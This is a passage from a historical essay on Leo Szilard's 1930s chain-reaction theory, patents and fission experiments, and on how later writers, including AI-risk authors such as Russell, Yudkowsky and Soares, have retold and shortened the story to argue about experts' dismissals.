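Together the two steps move one neutron from beryllium to carbon and would release about 3.3 MeV if the double neutron weighed as much as two free neutrons. Each cycle begins and ends with one double neutron, so the chain doesn't grow, and any loss stops it. It also needs the double neutron, which does not exist in any stable form. By April 1935 Szilard was insisting that two kinds of neutron had to take part. He suggested that a chain could grow if beryllium gave out two separate neutrons instead, but that reaction absorbs about 1.7 MeV.

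In the draft's third kind of chain reaction, neutrons alternate with radiation. One element captures a neutron and emits more than one burst of energetic radiation, and other elements absorb these bursts and release neutrons.

The part of the work that has lasted is his treatment of size. A neutron born near the surface of a lump of material is likely to escape, while one born deep inside is likely to hit something first. In the draft, Szilard considers a hollow sphere of chain-reacting material with a weak source of neutrons inside, and writes an equation for the density of neutrons, s, at a distance r from the centre:

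D · d²(rs)/dr² + A · rs = 0

D measures how readily neutrons spread out and A how fast they multiply. He sets D = aw/3 and A = w/(af), where w is the neutrons' average speed, a is the average distance between collisions, and f is the number of collisions needed to produce one new neutron. If the wall of the sphere is thin compared with its radius, the solution gives a critical thickness of

l = (πa/2) × √(f/3)

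With 5 centimetres between collisions and one new neutron for every ten collisions, l is about 14 centimetres. If it took forty collisions, the wall would have to be twice as thick. Szilard wrote that just below the critical thickness, a weak source could lead to a thousand times as many neutrons as it emitted, and that above it there would be an explosion. He added that water or lead around the sphere would scatter escaping neutrons back and reduce the thickness needed. The same draft describes pumps that drive water or mercury through the apparatus to a boiler, which supplies steam to a power plant.

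Readers still disagree about whether Szilard's patent describes a reactor, a bomb or neither. The case for neither is that nobody could have built anything from the published patent. The reactions it names do not work, and it identifies no fuel that would. A bomb must also release a lot of energy before the material blows itself apart, and Szilard had no figures to show that a chain reaction could do this. Michael Perrin (1949), an official in the British government's atomic energy division, took a similar view when he reviewed the application. He believed it depended on isotopes for which there was still no evidence, and judged that the patent would be legally invalid.

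Szilard's defenders reply that he was wrong about beryllium only because the published masses were wrong, that he had named uranium in 1934, and that inventors draft patents broadly so that rivals cannot get around them. They also point to the sentence about an explosion, which also appears in the published patent. The uranium argument is fairly weak. He chose uranium because it emits alpha particles, but radium also emits them and cannot sustain a chain reaction. He also named thorium, which cannot sustain one by itself. He did not know that a nucleus could split in two. Szilard had no material that would multiply neutrons as he needed, but his theory of how one would behave was sound. His reasoning about critical size does not depend on which element supplies the neutrons, and it applies to fission with little change.

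### Secrecy, and the other patent

Szilard wanted the patent kept secret because he had read Wells and thought a working chain reaction could produce violent explosions. British law at the time allowed this only if he assigned the patent to the government. He tried the War Office first, visiting the army's research department at Woolwich on 27 September 1935 to explain his ideas to its director of radiological research. Eleven days later Coombes (1935), the Director of Artillery, replied that the department saw "no reason to keep the specification secret" as far as it was concerned. Weart relates that Szilard had warned the government of a small but real possibility of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. The Admiralty agreed to take the patent, which Szilard assigned to it without payment. The patent was sealed in 1936 and stayed secret until September 1949.

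Patent 440,023 has the same title, *Improvements in or relating to the Transmutation of Chemical Elements*, and came from the same series of applications, so the two are easy to confuse. It was never secret, and the Patent Office issued it in December 1935. It covers the use of neutrons to make radioactive elements and the chemical separation of the products. Its American counterpart, *Process of Producing Radio-Active Elements* (Szilard, 1939), claims the British filing date of 12 March 1934. That date mattered to Szilard because it was thirteen days before Fermi's letter announcing that neutrons make elements radioactive.

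In 1949 Szilard proposed amending patent 440,023 to name uranium or thorium in one of its claims. Perrin objected that the patent mentioned them only as ingredients in a mixture of many elements to be exposed to neutrons. That mixture was for demonstrating radioactivity and had nothing to do with a chain reaction.

### Giving up, and fission

By 1935 Szilard suspected that neutrons might be knocking further neutrons out of a few elements, because they produced more kinds of radioactivity in those elements than the known isotopes could explain. The typescript of his 1946 lecture lists iridium, bromine and uranium, where "iridium" is probably a slip for indium, the element he went on to study. In 1938 he spent two weeks on indium in Rochester, New York, and found that he could explain the results without any splitting, but he had not got round to uranium.

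Szilard gradually lost faith in the chain reaction. He said in the lecture that between 1935 and 1938 he had become an expert, "a man who knows what cannot be done". On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work.

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin that same month. Szilard heard of it from Wigner in Princeton in January, and saw at once that the fragments ought to emit neutrons. Heavy nuclei need a higher proportion of neutrons than lighter ones. Uranium-238 has 146 neutrons to 92 protons, a ratio of 1.59, while barium-138, a stable nucleus about the size of a fragment, has a ratio of 1.46. When uranium splits, the fragments therefore have excess neutrons. In a letter soon afterwards, quoted in *Leo Szilard*, a history page from the US Department of Energy's OSTI, Szilard wrote of "all the hopes and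 fears" he had had in 1934 and 1935. He did not mention 1933, perhaps because the idea had been little more than a thought until he had a way to test it. On 26 January 1939 he telegraphed the Admiralty to cancel his withdrawal, and a letter followed on 2 February.

Szilard still had to show that fission releases neutrons. Since it also takes neutrons to split uranium, he needed a way to tell the new ones from the old. His work on beryllium provided one. A block of beryllium with radium inside gives off slow neutrons, so any fast ones that appear when uranium is placed nearby must come from fission. He borrowed $2,000 from an inventor, rented a gram of radium, and sent to Oxford for a beryllium block he had left there. Columbia University let him experiment for three months. Walter Zinn, a physicist there, already had a detector that could pick out fast neutrons.

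On 3 March 1939, after one afternoon's work, Szilard and Zinn saw the neutrons released by fission. Fermi, also at Columbia by then, had been using a source of fast neutrons, which made the neutrons from fission hard to distinguish. He borrowed Szilard's source and found them too, and Joliot's group in Paris found them with a different experiment. The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two neutrons; the true figure is about 2.5. That met the first condition for a chain reaction. But more than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which can absorb a neutron without splitting, and nobody yet knew whether enough neutrons would be left to keep a chain going.

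## How do later retellings change the story?

Szilard himself altered Rutherford's words. In the account he recorded in 1960, he recalled a newspaper report in which Rutherford dismissed any talk of liberating atomic energy "on an industrial scale" as moonshine. That phrase matches none of the six versions of the remark. Szilard had just described Wells's novel as being about liberating atomic energy "on a large scale for industrial purposes", so he may have confused the speech with the book. Herbert Anderson's *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* (1974) then quoted Szilard's wording as what the newspapers had reported. Anderson had worked with both Szilard and Fermi at Columbia, so a reader would have little reason to doubt him.

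Most of the later changes bring Rutherford and Szilard closer together, either in the same room or within the same day.

### Szilard in the audience

In *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history*, a 2013 Scientific American blog post for Szilard's 115th birthday, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar writes that Szilard "had just attended a lecture" by Rutherford when he stood at the kerb on 12 September 1933. But Szilard said he read about the speech in the newspapers, and Rutherford gave it in Leicester, some ninety miles from London. Jogalekar also says that Szilard had already thought deeply about nuclear matters in his morning baths, but the baths Szilard described were months later, in the spring of 1934.

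Retellings that put Szilard in the hall change what he was disagreeing with. Someone in the audience would have heard Rutherford's whole survey, including the part about neutrons, but Szilard had only the parts a reporter had included.

### Teller's angry Rutherford

Edward Teller, a Hungarian physicist who later helped design the hydrogen bomb, heard Rutherford lecture and remembered him as furious. In a recording on Web of Stories, Teller says Rutherford called people who thought nuclear energy could be released "complete fools", and repeated this in different words for twenty or twenty-five minutes. Teller says he then saw Szilard and learned that Rutherford had meant him. He adds that Rutherford's rejection annoyed Szilard so much that Szilard took out a patent.

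Teller explained the anger in his book *Energy from Heaven and Earth*. Ghosh (2012) quotes the passage in *Nuclear Energy and Rutherford-Szilard Episode*, a letter to an Indian weekly. Teller wrote that Szilard had gone to Rutherford shortly before the lecture to tell him how the energy of nuclei might be used. After a few sentences, "Rutherford threw him out of his office". Ghosh, who opposed nuclear power, took the story to mean that Rutherford saw the repulsion between nuclei as nature's warning to leave them alone.

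Teller doesn't say that the lecture was the Leicester speech. If it was, his story can't be right, because Szilard said he thought of the chain reaction only after reading about that speech, and *Nature*'s two-page report of it has one sentence on atomic power. The book puts the lecture in the mid-1930s, and in the recording Teller says it was at a meeting of an "American Association of Physicists", which is probably a slip. Writers on Szilard usually date his meeting with Rutherford to 1934. If Rutherford gave an angry lecture soon after that meeting, Teller had the order of events right.

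Szilard filed his first patent application on 12 March 1934, so a quarrel later that year cannot have provoked it. Teller says in the recording that he cannot tell whether the lecture or a conversation with Szilard came first.

Teller did not witness the scene in Rutherford's office. Szilard's *Reminiscences* describe approaches to Blackett and G. P. Thomson, but mention no visit to Rutherford in those years. The closest he comes is remarking that his 1934 experiments made his name in nuclear physics at Oxford but not at Cambridge, Rutherford's university. It is plausible that the two met and the meeting went badly, but the story that Rutherford threw him out is second-hand, and Teller published it decades later.

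Teller's memory of the physics may be more useful than his memory of the quarrel. In both tellings, Rutherford's reason is that nuclei are hard to bring together, and the book adds that they repel each other electrically. Even in Teller's version, where Rutherford is at his angriest, this objection applies only to charged projectiles such as protons and alpha particles, not to neutrons.

### A patent "to create explosions"

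Jardine's BBC essay *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb*, which argues for an October date, also says the patent clearly described "neutron induced chain reactions to create explosions". The patent does mention an explosion as the result of exceeding the critical thickness, but the machinery in Szilard's draft is for producing steam. Jardine may have been thinking of Szilard's fear of violent explosions, which was his reason for keeping the patent secret.

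Hargittai has Szilard foresee the bomb at the kerb, realising "to his horror", as the lights change, that the way is open to a new generation of bombs. Some of this scene comes from Szilard, whose 1960 account already includes an element "split by neutrons" and a sufficiently large mass, but the horror does not. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard writes that Wells's predictions "appeared suddenly real to me" only when he heard of fission in January 1939. Hargittai also writes that Szilard was working at St Bartholomew's Hospital at the time of the crossing and gave the Admiralty his patent in 1934. But Szilard first used the hospital's radium in the summer of 1934, as a guest, and was still offering the patent to the War Office in autumn 1935.

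### The word "ever"

In an essay from about 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that Rutherford said "no one could ever expect to derive power from splitting the atom". The word "ever" appears in Yudkowsky's paraphrase but not in the quotation that follows it, which is close to the sentence in The Times.

Only Eve's report of the speech has the word "ever", in the phrase "not likely ever". His passage has accompanied the traffic-light story since at least 1968, when it appeared in an editors' footnote to the crossing in *Reminiscences*, next to *Nature*'s sentence about "moonshine". Yudkowsky may have taken "ever" from there or from a later book, or he may have added it for emphasis.

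The word "ever" matters because he argues elsewhere in the essay that calling something impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample refutes it. Useful nuclear energy is one of his examples. The reactor is a counterexample if Rutherford said "ever". But if he said "with our present knowledge", as The New York Times reported, he was talking about 1933, and no later discovery could prove him wrong.

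Yudkowsky also exaggerates how hard it was to split nuclei in 1933 when he writes that it took "laborious hours and weeks" to split a handful. At Andrade's rate of one hit in 100,000,000, a beam of one millionth of an ampere would split about 60,000 lithium nuclei a second. The problem was the amount of energy needed to produce each hit.

### From impossible to solved in a day

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has told the story at least twice. In *The Myth Of AI*, a talk published on the website Edge, Lanier (2014) argued that fears of AI as a threat to human existence are a kind of mythology. Russell replied in a comment called "Of Myths and Moonshine". He took the date of 12 September from Rhodes and concluded that an authority may sometimes call something impossible only hours before someone has the insight that makes it possible.

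Five years later, Russell made a stronger claim in *Human Compatible*. In his account, Szilard reads The Times at breakfast, goes for a walk and invents the chain reaction, and the problem of liberating nuclear energy goes from impossible to "essentially solved in less than twenty-four hours". An essay on AI in the online magazine UnHerd similarly says that Szilard had the idea "literally the day after" the speech.

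The 2014 version is defensible if Rhodes's date is right, because it is about an idea. The phrase "essentially solved" is not defensible, because at the kerb Szilard knew what a material would have to do to sustain a chain reaction but not which element would do it. He spent much of the next five years on beryllium and indium, neither of which can sustain one.

| Event | Date | Time since the speech |
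|---|---|---|
| Szilard's idea | September or October 1933 | 1 day to several weeks |
| First patent application | 12 March 1934 | 6 months |
| Discovery of fission | December 1938 | 5 years 3 months |
| Szilard and Zinn see neutrons from fission | 3 March 1939 | about 5½ years |
| First reactor | 2 December 1942 | nearly 9 years 3 months |

Much work remained even after the discovery that fission releases neutrons. In the spring of 1939, Szilard, Fermi and Anderson tested uranium with water, which slows neutrons down. The uranium emitted more neutrons than it absorbed, and they were inclined to think that such a mixture would sustain a chain reaction. George Placzek, a physicist from Cornell, told them they were wrong. The water absorbed too many neutrons, and if they used less water, the uranium would absorb more neutrons without splitting. Szilard gave up on water, and by early July he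 favoured graphite on the basis of his calculations.

### "Nuts!"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares shorten the story at a different point. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with Szilard crossing the road in September 1933. "From there", they write, he had "a whole adventure" working out what to do with the idea, and in the next sentence he goes to the physicist Isidor Rabi, who consults Fermi. They give no date for this conversation but call Hitler Germany's "new chancellor", so a reader would naturally place it in 1933, although it took place in 1939.

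Szilard had just heard about fission, and if it was found to release neutrons, he wanted that kept from the Germans. He meant to contact Fermi at once, but he got soaked in the rain in Princeton and was ill with a fever for a week or more. Meanwhile Fermi had independently thought that fission might release neutrons, and he raised the possibility at a meeting in Washington on 26 January 1939, according to Anderson. Once Szilard had recovered, he went to see Rabi at Columbia and asked him to tell Fermi that fission very probably released neutrons, that this might lead to a chain reaction and to bombs, and that they ought to keep it secret.

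A few days later Szilard came back and asked what Fermi had said. Rabi told him Fermi had said "Nuts!" Rabi didn't know why, so they went to Fermi's office to ask. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could then follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a 10 per cent chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

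Szilard places this conversation shortly before his letter to Joliot of 2 February. Anderson's notebook shows that Fermi was back from Washington by 29 January, so the conversation probably took place between those dates. Szilard recalled the dialogue from memory twenty-one years later.

The date affects how one judges Fermi. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what physical argument he could have had for saying "Nuts!", and suggest that the idea may just have felt crazy to him. But he had himself raised the possibility that fission emits neutrons at the Washington meeting a few days earlier, and on 29 January he told Anderson which experiments he wanted done right away. As Anderson says, "nothing known then guaranteed the emission" of neutrons. Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent looks low, since he knew that the fragments would have too many neutrons, but he was already investigating the question. "Nuts!"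 may also have been his answer to the request for secrecy.

They also write that Fermi wanted to publish and "lost that argument", but he won it in the spring of 1939. At first he agreed to hold back the Columbia results because Szilard and Teller outvoted him. When he learned that Joliot's group was publishing, he insisted that secrecy was now pointless. The head of the physics department decided in favor of publishing, and the papers came out in April. American physicists began to withhold such results the following year.

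### What the argument needs

Russell, Yudkowsky and Soares all conclude that an expert's dismissal is weak evidence that a technology is far off. Russell's moral is that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy". Yudkowsky and Soares say that even a renowned expert's first intuitions are often a poor guide to drastic change. They reject the broader moral that we should worry about every remote possibility that could kill us.

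If a problem can go from impossible to solved overnight, as in the one-day version, it is dangerous to wait for signs of progress. But in the nuclear case there were signs. Hahn and Strassmann published their work on fission nearly four years before the first reactor ran, and by 30 January 1939 a news agency, Science Service, was describing a world on the brink of atomic power.

Russell could make his point about experts with better-documented dates. Szilard wrote to withdraw his patent on 21 December 1938, and Anderson dates the discovery of fission to 22 December. The man who had worked longest on the chain reaction therefore gave up in the same week that other people discovered the reaction he needed. His letter establishes when he gave up, and the example doesn't depend on guessing what Rutherford meant. But it took almost four more years to build a reactor, so these dates don't support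 "essentially solved" either.

The rest of the argument still holds with the longer gap. Anyone who took Rutherford's remark as a reason to ignore atomic energy for a generation would have been badly wrong. In his essay of about 2006, Yudkowsky also uses the Chicago reactor to argue separately that AI might improve abruptly after crossing some threshold, as a chain reaction grows abruptly once each neutron produces more than one successor. The physics in that comparison doesn't depend on anything that happened in 1933, though whether AI has such a threshold is a separate question.

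The best reply to complaints about the dates is on another page of the supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* Yudkowsky and Soares point out there that when Szilard warned the American government in 1939, he could not have said that a bomb would be ready to test in six years. Not knowing when something will arrive is different from knowing that it is a long way off. Russell adds in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that when to start worrying also depends on how long a solution will take. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. By this reasoning, nine years is a comfortable gap only if the precautions take less than nine years. Szilard disagreed with Fermi on a similar point. He said they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant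 playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

This story is weak evidence about experts in general, because it is a single case, retold because the expert seems to have been wrong. It shows that experts can be wrong to dismiss an idea, but not how often they are. Some dismissals in the same episode were correct. Rutherford was right about proton beams, and the British physicists who thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable were right about the mechanisms he was proposing. The outcome also doesn't show that Fermi's 10 per cent was unreasonable, since unlikely things sometimes happen. To find out how much weight a dismissal deserves, someone would have to collect many of them before knowing how they turned out.

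Russell has a partial answer. In 2014 he wrote that he didn't need proof of disaster, only a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility". One case is enough to show that something can happen, but its details have to be right, and Szilard did not solve the problem in a day. Yudkowsky and Soares also offer other cases. In one, superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025. This is better evidence than the traffic light because the forecasters recorded their estimate before anyone knew the outcome, but Yudkowsky and Soares still chose this forecast because it failed.
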